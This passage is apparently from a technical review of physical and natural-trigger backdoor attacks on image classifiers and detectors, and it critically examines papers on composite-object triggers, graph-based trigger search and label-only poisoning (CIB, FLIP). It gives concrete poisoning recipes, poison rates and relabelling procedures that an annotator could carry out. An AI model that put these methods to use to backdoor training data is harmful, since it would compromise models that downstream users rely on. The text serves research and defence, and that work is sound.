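To make the trigger harder to detect, the attackers trained the classifier not to rely on simple features of the repainted images. They first looked for neurons that reacted much more strongly to the repainted images than to the originals. They then trained a second network to change ordinary images slightly so that the images strongly activated those neurons. They added the changed images to the training set with correct labels, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process until they could find no more simple features. The attack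 success rate stayed high throughout.

Calling the purple filter a "sunset" trigger can be misleading, because the network can rely on any feature that the poisoned images share and the clean ones lack. It might therefore respond to purple light at noon, or fail to respond to a real sunset that is mostly orange. Cheng and colleagues used images from the same generator for training and testing, so their results don't show how the model would classify a photograph taken at dusk.

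In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022), Sun, Zhou and colleagues used rain, snow and light as triggers to attack a model that estimates how many people are in a photograph. The model outputs a density map instead of a label. They resized a picture of rain, snow or light to match the photograph and blended the two, taking 70% of the brightness from the photograph and 30% from the trigger picture. They also altered the recorded positions of people in the poisoned images so that the model would count too few or too many.

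Researchers poisoned 20% of the training images. Small patches barely changed the model's estimates, but dense patterns across the whole image worked, and rain and snow were more effective than light. An attacker can use a single trigger picture for the whole dataset, but a model trained this way may learn to recognise one particular arrangement of streaks, whereas real rain looks different in every photograph.

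Shadows have a longer record in adversarial attacks on ordinary models than as backdoor triggers. *Stealthy Physical Backdoor Attacks against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists shadows and raindrops among the natural effects that attackers have used to fool traffic-sign classifiers without poisoning them. A test of a shadow backdoor would therefore also need to include an unpoisoned model for comparison.

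### Tests with real cameras

Simulated triggers will probably lose some of their effect in front of a camera, which changes their appearance and position. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that attacks with a fixed trigger become much less effective when either differs between training and testing. Objects can still work as triggers despite these changes. Wenger and colleagues cite a lane-detection attack in which the attackers poisoned the training set with digitally edited images and then activated the backdoor with real traffic cones.

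Jiang and colleagues ran the closest test of a simulated scene effect, using a coloured filter over a car's camera as the trigger. They simulated the filter by adding a fixed amount of red, green and blue to every pixel, up to 0.15 for each colour. They chose the amounts with a genetic algorithm, which starts with 200 random tints and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. They poisoned 5% of the training set with the chosen tint, and gave another 5% random tints and correct labels to teach the model to ignore other filters.

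In digital tests on two datasets and two architectures, the ASR was between 96.5% and 98.8%. With three real filters it was between 90.5% and 96.2%, a loss of about 2 to 7 points. A uniform tint is probably one of the easiest effects to simulate, because it changes the whole picture in the same way. Reflections and rain are much less regular, so the small loss here is little evidence of how much ASR they would lose.

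The filter test also leaves it unclear how specific the trigger is. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most coloured filters can serve as triggers, although they had designed the training so that random filters would not. These statements are compatible if they trained a separate model for each filter, but if one model responded to all three filters, the training did not work as designed. The results also seem to contain a copying error, because two different combinations of dataset and architecture have identical clean accuracies in all four physical tests.

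The same researchers tried chipped paint, which they simulated with white pixels along the edges of signs. They then imitated the damage on ten real signs and took 1,000 photographs. The ASR was 91.5% to 93.5%, compared with 96% to 99.7% in digital tests. The sample of ten signs is still small, though broader than the three green cars.

Mud spots vary in shape, so *BadLANE*, the attack in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), uses a trigger with no fixed outline. Its training examples simulate a range of driving conditions. Mud spots of various shapes activated the backdoor in both digital and physical tests, although further training on clean data could weaken it.

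Other attackers control the light itself. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) proposes smart LED bulbs whose brightness varies in a pattern that people cannot see but a camera can record. According to *LaserGuider* (2024), an earlier LED attack needed its lamp very close to both the object and the camera. *LaserGuider* instead projects laser spots onto traffic signs from a distance. It reports an ASR above 90% and includes a dataset of real signs with laser spots.

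*Flashy Backdoor* (2024) attacks a system that uses an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete frames. The attackers trained the backdoor on digital flashes, then reproduced them with a household torch and a red laser pointer. The laser worked equally well from different positions, but the torch's beam spread out as the distance grew and stopped producing a proper trigger.

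Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FRBAT*, measured how much the surrounding light affects such an attack. They painted traffic signs with fluorescent ink that is invisible until lit by an ultraviolet lamp. The training images contained simulated green patches at a poison rate of 5%, and digital ASR averaged about 97% on each of three datasets.

Outdoors, the ASR was between 90% and 100% at 1 and 2 metres, both by day and by night. At night, it was at least 90% at 3 metres, and at 4 metres it ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the angle. There are no daytime results beyond 2 metres. All the results are multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten trials per condition. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between day and night to the lamp's beam, which spreads with distance until it is too weak to make the ink glow in bright surroundings.

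## Two familiar objects together as the trigger

An object that a classifier already recognises makes a poor trigger on its own, because the attacker's label conflicts with the correct one every time the object appears. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this conflict by using two familiar objects together as the trigger. The backdoored model labels each object correctly when it appears alone, and gives the attacker's label only when both appear.

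In one face-recognition example, the model recognises Aaron Eckhart and Lopez Obrador in separate photographs, but identifies a picture of both men as a third person, Casy Preslar. Any photographs of the two should work, so a pair of accomplices could appear on camera together and be admitted as someone else. In another example, an object detector reports a traffic light when a photograph shows a person holding an umbrella overhead.

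The attacker here is an outsourced trainer with access to the training data. Lin and colleagues also tried the attack without that data, using artificial images reconstructed from a trained model, but these images were too similar to each other for the network to learn the combination.

### Why a pair can work

Before choosing a label, a classifier gives every class a score. Lin and colleagues observe that when a picture contains objects from two classes, both classes get high scores, even if the training pictures showed only one object at a time. The network can therefore already detect both objects in the trigger, and the attacker only has to change the label it outputs when those two classes both score high.

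A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let a and b be the scores for the two trigger classes, and suppose the target class gets a score of a + b − t, where t is a fixed threshold. The target class wins if

a + b − t > max(a, b), which is the same as min(a, b) > t.

With t = 5, a picture of the first object alone might have a = 10 and b = 0. The target class then scores 5 and loses. If both objects are present and a = b = 10, the target class scores 15 and wins.

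A real network has a harder task because it must also keep recognising ordinary pictures of the target class. Lin and colleagues tested how much of a network they had to retrain to make a CIFAR-10 model label an aeroplane and a car together as a bird. Retraining only the last layer of a clean model gave an ASR of 22.5%. Retraining the last three layers gave 62.8% and the last five gave 77.0%, compared with 80.8% for a model trained from scratch. Redirecting the existing scores therefore accounts for only part of the attack's success on CIFAR-10. This explanation fits face recognition better, where retraining only the last three layers gave an ASR of 86.3%.

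### Mixing two pictures

CIFAR-10 pictures show one main object each, and the face dataset had no test pictures of the two trigger people together. Lin and colleagues therefore combined pictures with a program they call a mixer, which they adapted to each kind of picture.

The half-concat mixer cuts two pictures in half and joins a half of one to a half of the other. It suits CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, where the pictures are 32 × 32 pixels and the object fills most of the frame. The mixer chooses the halves at random, so every important part of an object should appear in some of the combinations.

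The crop-and-paste mixer suits larger pictures with a small area of interest. For faces, it cuts out one person's face and pastes it into the background of another person's photograph, without letting the two faces overlap much. It varies the size and position of the pasted face to make the combinations more diverse.

The training data then has three parts:

- **Normal pictures** come from the original dataset and keep their correct labels.
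- **Mixed pictures** combine two pictures of the same class, such as two cars, and keep that class's label.
- **Poisonous pictures** combine one picture from each trigger class and carry the target label.

The normal pictures help the attacker as well as the user. Each correctly labelled picture of only a car or only an aeroplane trains the network not to activate the backdoor when just one of the two objects is present.

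The attacker generates new combinations for every pass through the data, with equal numbers of normal and mixed pictures. The number of poisoned pictures equals the average size of a class. When there are many classes, the poisoned pictures can be a tiny share of the dataset, but they still make up about half of the pictures with the target label.

Lin and colleagues also add a second term to the training error:

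total error = classification error + α × contrastive error.

The contrastive error, weighted by α, is low when the network represents pictures with the same label similarly and pictures with different labels differently. It applies only to pictures labelled as one of the two trigger classes or the target class. Because the poisonous pictures carry the target label, this term moves their representations towards those of real target pictures and away from those of pictures with either trigger object alone. The researchers added it to make training more stable, but they do not report how well the attack works without it.

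### The cropping edge

Both mixers leave a visible edge where the two pictures meet. If only the poisoned pictures had this edge, the network could use it to predict the target label and ignore the objects. The mixed pictures prevent this because they have the same kind of edge and come from every class.

Lin and colleagues tested the importance of this step by training a CIFAR-10 model without mixed pictures. Its ASR was 98.4%, compared with 80.8% for the full method. They then scanned the model with Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which raises the activity of individual neurons to see whether the label changes and reconstructs a possible trigger from the suspicious neurons. ABS recovered a straight line that matched the mixer's vertical cut. Adding this line to clean pictures changed their labels in every case.

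The network had learned the edge instead of the combination, much as the "sunset" classifier of Cheng and colleagues had learned a purple tint. The version without mixed pictures would look like the better attack if judged by ASR alone. With the mixed pictures included, the pattern ABS recovered changed only 22% of labels, about the same as the 24% for a clean model.

The training set also needed normal pictures. When the researchers trained only on mixed and poisonous pictures, clean accuracy fell to 78.7%, and ABS found an image filter that changed the label every time. They think the filter reflected the edges left by cropping.

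The control rules out the edge as a complete explanation. But the poisoned images are the only training images that combine two different classes, so a network could learn to predict "bird" whenever the two halves show different classes, even a dog and a ship.

Lin and colleagues propose a defence that gives some evidence against this. It mixes random pairs of pictures and counts the model's predictions. The backdoored model tended to classify mixtures containing aeroplanes or cars as "bird", and this association was much stronger than any in a clean model. However, the signal was weak when the defender joined the pictures along a diagonal that the attacker had not used. This suggests that the CIFAR-10 backdoor responds to the two trigger objects but depends partly on how the pictures are joined.

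### Results on objects, signs and faces

The table shows the main results for image classification. The poison rate is the share of poisoned images in each pass through the training data.

| Dataset | Poison rate | Clean accuracy without attack | Clean accuracy with attack | ASR, pair alone | ASR, pair with a third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 9.1% | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | Not tested |
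| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 2.3% | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | Not tested |
| YouTube Face (1,283 people) | 0.08% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |

For the last column, Lin and colleagues pasted the two trigger faces into the background of a photograph of a third person. The model had never trained on such pictures, yet its ASR fell by less than five points. They attribute the drop to the third person's features, which compete with those of the pair. They did not run this test on objects or signs because the pictures were too small.

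They write that clean models rarely gave the target answer on these images, but do not report the rate. This is still a better baseline than the reflection and airliner experiments had.

Clean accuracy is stronger evidence for the claim about single objects on CIFAR-10 than on faces. The two trigger classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10, so even if they accounted for the entire 0.3-point loss, their accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points on average. In the face dataset, one person is about 0.08% of the classes, so the model could stop recognising Eckhart completely and the rounded overall accuracy might not change.

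The results are also weak evidence about unedited photographs, because the mixer produced both the training and test images. The researchers made some more natural-looking face pictures in Photoshop, and the attack succeeded on eight of nine that showed only the pair and seven of nine that included a third person. These samples are so small that an attack that worked 60% of the time would still succeed on at least eight of nine pictures in about 7% of such tests.

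Adding more people to the trigger had little effect on the ASR, which was 85.0% with three people and 83.6% with four. An attacker can therefore use a larger group to reduce accidental activation, since four particular people appear together much less often than two.

### A person under an umbrella

An attacker does not need a mixer to backdoor an object detector. A detector draws a labelled box around each object, so its training photographs often contain several labelled objects. The attacker can search the existing labels for a suitable pair and then change only the labels. These photographs have no cropping edge, so the attacker does not need mixed pictures either.

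For the umbrella trigger, Lin and colleagues searched COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, for a person and an umbrella that met four conditions:

1. The centre of the umbrella's box is above the top of the person's box.
2. The person's centre lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella.
3. The boxes overlap by more than 7% of their combined area.
4. The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, which suggests that both are at a similar distance from the camera.

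The backdoored detector had a mean average precision of 0.769 on test photographs with the trigger when trained on natural examples, and 0.727 when a mixer made the training examples. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed objects and false detections. On ordinary photographs, the detector trained on natural examples scored 0.566, compared with 0.568 for a clean detector.

The researchers repeated the attack with other pairs. A person walking a dog was detected as a stop sign (0.75), and a cake with a knife as a bowl (0.645). The weakest result was 0.521, for a keyboard and mouse detected as a toaster in a dataset with many missing or incorrect labels. The paper's headline ASR of 76.5% has no clear meaning because it averages these detection scores with percentages from classification tasks, one of which uses text. The average for the three image-classification tasks is 84.2%.

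Lin and colleagues also activated the umbrella backdoor with a few new photographs of their own. They did not measure accidental activation, but the poison rate gives a rough estimate. On COCO, the poisoned photographs averaged about 0.7% of the training set, and all were ordinary scenes that happened to contain the trigger. In similar photographs, the trigger would appear about once in 140 pictures, and far more often in pictures of wet streets.

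### The umbrella trigger on video

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same trigger, a person under an umbrella, in an attack that an annotator could carry out. Its rule requires the top of the person's bounding box to fall between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's whole width to fit within the umbrella's. The rule matches 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, or 1.5%. One version of the attack relabels the person as a stop sign. Another deletes the person's label so that the detector would learn not to detect anyone under an umbrella.

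Two detectors were tested on video filmed with a phone. In six videos with different lighting, distances and viewing angles, the average ASR was between 98.8% and 99.7%. In three more videos, the umbrella moved in and out of position, and the average ASR was between 95.4% and 98.0% on the frames that met the rule. These three videos contain thousands of frames but only two people and two umbrellas, so the frames are far from independent.

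Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the backdoor fired when a person and an umbrella were both visible but did not meet the attacker's rule. The rate was below 1.5% in ten of twelve tests. In the other two, which used the same video and the newer detector, it was 4.5% and 11.0%. Errors in that video occurred when the umbrella was close to the edge of the permitted area. The detector learns only an approximation of the rule's exact boundary from examples.

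The detector's internal outputs show more directly that it uses both objects. In a picture of three people, only the one under the umbrella received a high "stop sign" score. The high score appeared in a layer that divides the picture into a 40 × 40 grid, but not in one that uses an 80 × 80 grid. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each cell of the finer grid covers too little of the scene to include both the person and the umbrella.

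In their tests, ASR rose with the poison rate and levelled off above 0.9%. An attacker who can change only labels cannot add photographs of the pair, so the pair must already be common enough in the dataset. If at least 0.9% of the training photographs must show the pair, and the detector is later used on similar photographs, about one in 110 will activate the backdoor by accident. The threshold probably depends on the detector and the trigger, since Lin and colleagues had some success with lower rates.

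### Other combinations

The training data must be different when the two trigger objects are not classes in the model. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) planted backdoors that respond to two accessories worn together, such as a hat and a bow tie. A face dataset does not systematically include correctly labelled pictures of people wearing only one of the two accessories, so the researchers made some. Each batch of 32 training images had 12 clean pictures, 10 with both accessories and the target label, and 10 with only one accessory and the correct label.

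Across ten such models, the average ASR was 99.95% with both accessories and 1.2% with only one. The face experiment by Lin and colleagues lacks this direct test of single objects. But training used falsified labels for nearly a third of each batch, and the accessories were digital overlays.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that controls a robot. Its two triggers are an altered starting pose and a faint pattern added to the camera image, neither of which is a familiar object. In the poisoned examples, 58% of frames have both triggers and the attacker's chosen action. The rest have only the pose or part of the pattern, and keep the correct action. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a combination of subject, action, object and scene in a written prompt as its trigger, and tests whether prompts missing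 some of these parts also activate the backdoor.

Other recent attacks use a single familiar concept, which is easier when the model's output is not limited to one label. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) made image-captioning models insert a fixed phrase whenever a chosen concept, such as a surfboard, was prominent in an unedited photograph. A caption can describe the surfboard correctly and still contain the attacker's phrase, so the attacker does not need a second object to avoid a conflict between the two. *FlowHijack* (2026) attacks robot-control models, using the state of an object or a detail of the scene, such as a potted plant in the background, as the trigger.

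Co-occurrence can also help an attack without being its trigger. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) used a single pasted object, such as a motorcycle, as the trigger to attack models that label every pixel of a street scene. To make the model label a cyclist as road, they changed the cyclist's pixels to "road" in the training labels, then changed a few of them to classes that often appear near roads, such as pavement and cars. Their ASR was on average 15.55 percentage points higher than that of an earlier attack with a natural trigger. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* counts how often objects appear together to find single objects in existing photo collections that could serve as triggers.

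## Everyday objects already in ImageNet and Open Images

Lin and colleagues chose the umbrella trigger themselves, then searched COCO for photographs of umbrellas. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that searches a whole public dataset for objects that would make good triggers. They did not take or edit any photographs. They describe this work in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, the conference version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*.

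The trigger is one object, such as a pair of jeans, that appears alongside the object the classifier should name. The backdoored model labels a guitar correctly when it appears without jeans but gives the attacker's label when someone in jeans is holding it.

The researchers wanted photographs for studying such backdoors, but collecting them by hand is slow. Wenger and other colleagues had already tested real objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020). Their face dataset took months to put together, though it had only ten people and about 3,000 photographs.

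### Turning photographs into a graph

The method needs a list of the objects in each photograph. Open Images, a public collection of about 1.7 million photographs, already includes these lists. People have checked the labels, which cover 483 kinds of object and average 9.8 per photograph.

ImageNet has only one label per image, so Wenger and colleagues used extra labels from another team's recognition model. They kept only labels with a confidence above 0.994, a cut-off they chose by checking 20 images by hand. At that cut-off, the model gave those images 14 wrong labels and missed 16 objects. ImageNet images average 2.9 objects each, or about 58 for 20 images, so perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong.

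The search then has four steps:

1. Make each kind of object a vertex, which is a point in the graph.
2. Join two vertices with an edge if the objects appear together in at least 15 photographs. The number of shared photographs is the edge's weight.
3. Score each vertex for centrality, a measure of how well connected it is, and take the highest-scoring objects as candidate triggers.
4. For each candidate, collect the objects joined to it and look for the largest group with no edges between its members. These become the classifier's classes.

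A good trigger appears with many other objects, and often enough with each to supply training examples. Centrality is a quick way to find such objects. The researchers compared four measures, each with and without edge weights:

- **Degree** counts an object's edges or adds up their weights.
- **Closeness** is higher when the paths from an object to all the others are short.
- **Eigenvector centrality** gives more credit for edges to objects that are themselves well connected.
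- **Betweenness** measures how often an object lies on the shortest path between two others.

For object i, betweenness is

c(i) = sum over pairs j, k of σ_jk(i) / σ_jk,

where σ_jk is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and σ_jk(i) is the number of those that pass through i.

The paper's appendix defines path length for weighted closeness and betweenness as the sum of the path's edge weights. Taken literally, this means objects that often appear together count as far apart, which is the opposite of what the search needs. The main experiments appear to use unweighted betweenness, which avoids the problem.

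Step 4 keeps the classes from interfering with each other. If "guitar" and "microphone" were both classes, many of the poisoned guitar pictures would also contain a microphone, and the network might associate microphones with the attacker's label.

### An invented example with jeans

Suppose a small dataset has these counts:

| Pair | Photographs with both |
|---|---|
| Jeans and guitar | 120 |
| Jeans and motorcycle | 90 |
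| Jeans and microphone | 80 |
| Jeans and helmet | 70 |
| Jeans and scarf | 60 |
| Jeans and teapot | 6 |
| Motorcycle and helmet | 85 |
| Guitar and microphone | 75 |
| Helmet and scarf | 30 |
| Guitar and scarf | 9 |

The threshold of 15 removes two edges, jeans–teapot and guitar–scarf. The teapot now has no edges and drops out.

Jeans have five edges left, helmets have three, and every other object has two. Betweenness separates them more clearly. The other five objects form ten pairs, three of which have a direct edge. For six of the remaining seven pairs, the only shortest path runs through jeans. Motorcycle and scarf have two shortest paths, one through jeans and one through helmets, so jeans and helmets each get half a point. Jeans therefore score 6.5, helmets 0.5 and everything else 0, which makes jeans the obvious trigger.

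The remaining edges between the other objects are guitar–microphone, motorcycle–helmet and helmet–scarf. A program that picks guitar and then helmet can't add a third object, because each of the other three shares an edge with one of them. Guitar, motorcycle and scarf form a group of three with no edges between them, and no such group of four exists.

Mathematicians call the largest such group a maximum independent set. Finding one in a large graph is very slow, so Wenger and colleagues run a faster algorithm several times. Each run gives a group to which nothing more can be added, such as guitar and helmet, though a larger group may exist.

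The threshold can also hide real overlap. Guitars and scarves appear together in nine photographs here, but the search treats them as if they never do. For the jeans trigger in ImageNet, clean accuracy fell steadily as the threshold rose above 20, because more overlapping classes ended up in the same group.

### Poisoning by relabelling

To plant the backdoor, the attacker chooses a target class, such as "scarf", and relabels the 120 guitar photographs and 90 motorcycle photographs that contain jeans as "scarf". Photographs of guitars, motorcycles and scarves without jeans keep their correct labels. If the training set also has 280 photographs without jeans for each of the three classes, the 210 relabeled photographs give a poison rate of 20%.

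This step changes no images, so someone who only labels the data could carry it out. It is dirty-label poisoning, which leaves wrong labels in the data, but Wenger and colleagues argue that modern datasets are too large for people to check by hand.

### Triggers in the real datasets

The researchers kept only triggers that could poison at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean photographs and 50 containing the trigger. They also removed human-related triggers such as "man" and "human hand", which could activate the backdoor by accident. The table shows the six triggers they used in their main experiments.

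| Dataset | Trigger | Some of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Jeans | Moped, Siberian husky, carousel, photocopier |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | Tiger, red wolf, toucan, baseball player |
| ImageNet | Doormat | Loafer, beagle, guinea pig |
| Open Images | Wheel | Ambulance, train, wheelchair, limousine |
| Open Images | Jeans | Guitar, motorcycle, horse, high heels |
| Open Images | Chair | Book, tent, swimming pool, Christmas tree |

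The paper describes these as ten-class datasets, but it lists only nine classes for the doormat and eight for jeans in Open Images. The chain-link fence is also missing from the appendix's list of all candidate triggers.

Some of these objects would be poor triggers in practice. Ambulances and limousines have wheels, so a model with a wheel backdoor could misclassify almost any ordinary photograph of one. This clearly violates Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's condition that images with the trigger should be a small part of normal use. The method counts how often objects appear together, but it does not distinguish a separate object from one that is part of another object.

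Jeans pose a different problem because photographs of them usually include a person. A network trained on guitars with jeans could learn to respond to people, a kind of trigger the researchers had tried to exclude. The accuracy figures cannot rule this out, since nearly all the test photographs with jeans presumably show people too. The researchers also used heat maps to see which parts of an image influenced the model's answer. In Open Images, the maps highlighted some part of the trigger in 83% of the chair photographs they checked, but in only 41% of the jeans photographs.

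### Attack results

Wenger and colleagues started with a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer and retrained its last three layers on each new dataset. They poisoned 20% of the training set. Each figure below is an average over three triggers, with several target classes. The "centrality alone" row gives the results when they skipped the independent set and allowed classes that often appear together.

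| | Open Images: clean accuracy | Open Images: ASR | ImageNet: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% ± 2 | 0% ± 0 | 81% ± 2 | 0% ± 0 |
| Centrality alone | 58% ± 5 | 63% ± 8 | 59% ± 4 | 71% ± 8 |
| Centrality and independent set | 72% ± 1 | 68% ± 3 | 70% ± 3 | 58% ± 10 |

On Open Images, the independent set improved both clean accuracy and ASR, which Wenger and colleagues take as support for including the step. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 11 points but ASR fell by 13, although the ASR figures vary enough that the fall could be chance. Together, the results are good evidence that separating the classes helps clean accuracy, but mixed evidence that it strengthens the backdoor.

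Even the benefit to clean accuracy is hard to attribute. Classes that often appear together are difficult to tell apart without poisoning, because one photograph may show two of them. The table has only one clean model per dataset for comparison, so it does not show how much of the drop to 58% comes from the backdoor.

The 0% baseline is also surprisingly low. A ten-class model with a 21% error rate would give any particular wrong label to about 2% of images if its errors were evenly spread. A 2% baseline would hardly affect the conclusion, though, because the ASRs are much higher.

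The choice of network made a moderate difference. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, ResNet had a clean accuracy of 77% and an ASR of 75%. DenseNet had 74% and 67%, VGG16 had 69% and 69%, and Inception had 70% and 61%. ResNet also did best on ImageNet, where ASRs for the jeans trigger ranged from 59% to 71%.

### Why 20% is a high price

Most of the attacks in earlier sections needed a much lower poison rate and succeeded more often. Wenger and colleagues took the 20% rate from the 2020 study *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. That study included a small test on nine kinds of household object, with a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger, and reports that clean accuracy and ASR in the test both levelled off at around 90% once the poison rate passed 5%.

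The 2022 paper reports 89% clean accuracy and 84% ASR for the sticker at a 20% poison rate, about 16 or 17 points above its Open Images averages. Its abstract nevertheless describes the new models as behaviourally equivalent to those trained on hand-collected photographs, which seems to overstate the similarity. The sticker probably gets better results partly because it is bright and always looks the same, while jeans vary in colour and cut and may be partly hidden. The photographs in the public datasets are also more cluttered.

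At a 20% poison rate, a ten-class dataset with 250 clean photographs per class needs 625 poisoned ones, all labelled as the target class. About 70% of the pictures with that label would then be mislabelled, and a person who opened ten of them at random would almost certainly notice.

The rate is also possible only because the researchers built a small dataset around the trigger. Their example graph for jeans in Open Images has five classes, each with between 81 and 268 photographs that also contain jeans, for a total of 709. If an attacker relabelled all 709 in the full collection of 1.7 million, the poison rate would be about 0.04%. The researchers did not test at that scale. When they added ten unpoisoned classes to the jeans dataset instead of five, the ASR fell from 68% to 63% on Open Images and from 64% to 58% on ImageNet.

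In their tests, a higher poison rate increased both ASR and clean accuracy. The rise in clean accuracy is unexpected, since more false labels would normally lower it. Perhaps a network trained on few poisoned examples learns the trigger imprecisely and gives the target label to some pictures without jeans, while one trained on more examples makes this mistake less often. If so, an attacker with few suitable photographs would get a backdoor that is weaker and easier to notice.

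Another obstacle is the loss of clean accuracy, which was 7 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet, compared with less than one point for the object pairs of Lin and colleagues. The true loss would be larger, because Wenger and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on photographs without the trigger. If one in ten of a user's photographs contained jeans, the Open Images model would be right on 72% of the others but at most about 32% of those with jeans, for an overall accuracy of about 68%. A user who had trained a clean model on similar data would notice the difference, but one without a comparison might just think the task was hard.

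A real attacker usually cannot choose the classes either. Wenger and colleagues note that their method can also start from a particular class and look for triggers that would poison it, which is closer to an attacker's position. But the victim's other classes may often appear together, in which case the attacker loses the benefit of the independent set.

### Useful data, with a weak backdoor

These weaknesses matter less for the paper's stated purpose. Researchers can use the released code to produce many physical-trigger datasets from existing photographs, with more variety than a few people wearing the same accessories. However, the backdoors are weak, working only two-thirds of the time. Most of the defences tested in the paper did poorly on these models, but they might have missed the backdoors because the triggers are natural or because the backdoors are weak. Finding out which would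 require comparison with a stamped-patch backdoor of similar strength.

*Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (2023) addresses the same shortage of photographs with generative models, which create or edit images from a written prompt. Its framework also has a module that suggests triggers, so researchers are not limited to objects that already appear together often enough.

The photographs in a "natural backdoor dataset" are natural, but the backdoors exist only after someone falsifies the labels. Other researchers have looked for weaknesses that need no false labels. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, examined 54 ordinary pre-trained models and found 315 trigger-like weaknesses, which they attribute mainly to the make-up of the training data. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, found patterns in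 unpoisoned ImageNet images that are strongly linked to certain labels and change the predictions of several kinds of network in predictable ways.

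## Attacks that change only the training labels

Unlike Wenger and colleagues, who could choose a trigger and then build a dataset around it, an annotator has to work with the images provided. Four attacks work under this constraint. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, known as CIB, on models that list several objects in each photograph. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes FLIP, which attacks models that give one label per image. The other two are CIBA, from *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* by Rong and colleagues, and GCB, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2025.

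Most of these attacks still alter the test image. FLIP uses only labels to imitate a synthetic trigger, which the attacker must add to the test image. GCB feeds the test image and its true label to a generator, a neural network that alters the image. CIB, however, can be triggered by an unaltered photograph that shows the right combination of objects.

| Attack | Training images that get a false label | Trigger | Test image |
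|---|---|---|---|
| CIB | Photographs with a chosen combination of objects | That combination, such as a person and a car | Unaltered |
| FLIP | Images whose false labels best imitate training on triggered images | A synthetic pattern, such as a faint wave | Attacker adds the pattern |
| CIBA | The 5% with the highest score for one corner of the image | A high score in that corner | Unaltered if the score is already high, otherwise slightly edited |
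| GCB | The images that a recognition network scores highest | A feature found by the network, usually a colour | Generator repaints it, given its true label |

### Deleting "car" from street photographs

A multi-label model gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each category, so it can report a person, a car and a traffic light in the same photograph. COCO's 80 categories allow 2⁸⁰ possible combinations. Chen and colleagues narrow them down in three steps:

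1. Discard combinations with too many categories.
2. Keep those that appear in a suitable share of the training images. This share determines the poison rate.
3. Choose the one that would do the most damage in the model's intended use.

The attacker then edits the labels of the photographs that contain the combination. Deleting a label teaches the model to miss an object, adding one teaches it to report an object that isn't there, and swapping two makes it mistake one object for another.

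In the main experiments, the attacker deletes a label that is part of the trigger. In VOC07, the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, a person and a car appear together in about 5% of the training images, and the attacker deletes "car" from those images. In COCO, the trigger is a person, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker deletes "traffic light" from 1.5% of the training images.

On VOC07, one clean model failed to report the car in 9.4% of the trigger photographs, and another in 23.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the backdoored models only on trigger photographs that the clean models had labelled correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) for the two architectures was 88.1% and 93.8% on VOC07, and 89.1% and 96.1% on COCO. The paper's headline figure of 98% comes from the best point during training, but a user would normally keep the version with the best clean performance.

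These test photographs are unedited, so the experiment measures natural activation directly, which the tests with added reflections or joined pictures could not do. Accidental activation is also routine, because the VOC07 backdoor makes the model overlook cars when a person is present, and about one in twenty ordinary photographs shows both.

Chen and colleagues compared triggers of two to six categories, with 280 relabelled photographs for each, and the ASR fell as the number of categories increased. They suggest that photographs with only some of the trigger objects weaken the backdoor because they keep their correct labels, and a longer combination has more of these partial matches. Lin and colleagues saw little such effect when they added faces to their trigger, but they could make as many poisoned pictures as they liked.

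CIB does not carry over well to ordinary classification, where each image has only one label and so there are no label combinations. Jha and colleagues point out that CIB then amounts to giving the target label to random images of the source class. In their tests, this method needed roughly ten times as many false labels as FLIP.

### Teaching a pattern that no training image contains

FLIP starts with a trigger that the attacker has already chosen. In the main experiment, this is a faint wave pattern, and the attacker wants the model to label trucks with the pattern as deer. The attack has three steps:

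1. The attacker makes a private copy of the dataset, adds 5,000 truck pictures with the pattern and the label "deer", and trains several "expert" models on it. These models have an ordinary backdoor. The attacker saves their weights at many points during training.
2. The attacker searches for labels that give the clean images the same effect on training. At this stage, a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer.
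3. For each image, the attacker subtracts the score of the correct class from the score of the best wrong class. The images with the largest differences get that wrong class as their label.

Step 2 compares two updates to the same model. Let W be an expert's saved weights. One training step on a batch that includes triggered images changes W to A. A step on the same batch, but with clean versions of those images and the attacker's labels, changes W to B. The search adjusts the labels to reduce

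‖A − B‖² / ‖A − W‖².

A value of zero would mean the clean images had changed the weights exactly as the triggered images did. Dividing by the size of the expert's step stops the large early steps from dominating the search.

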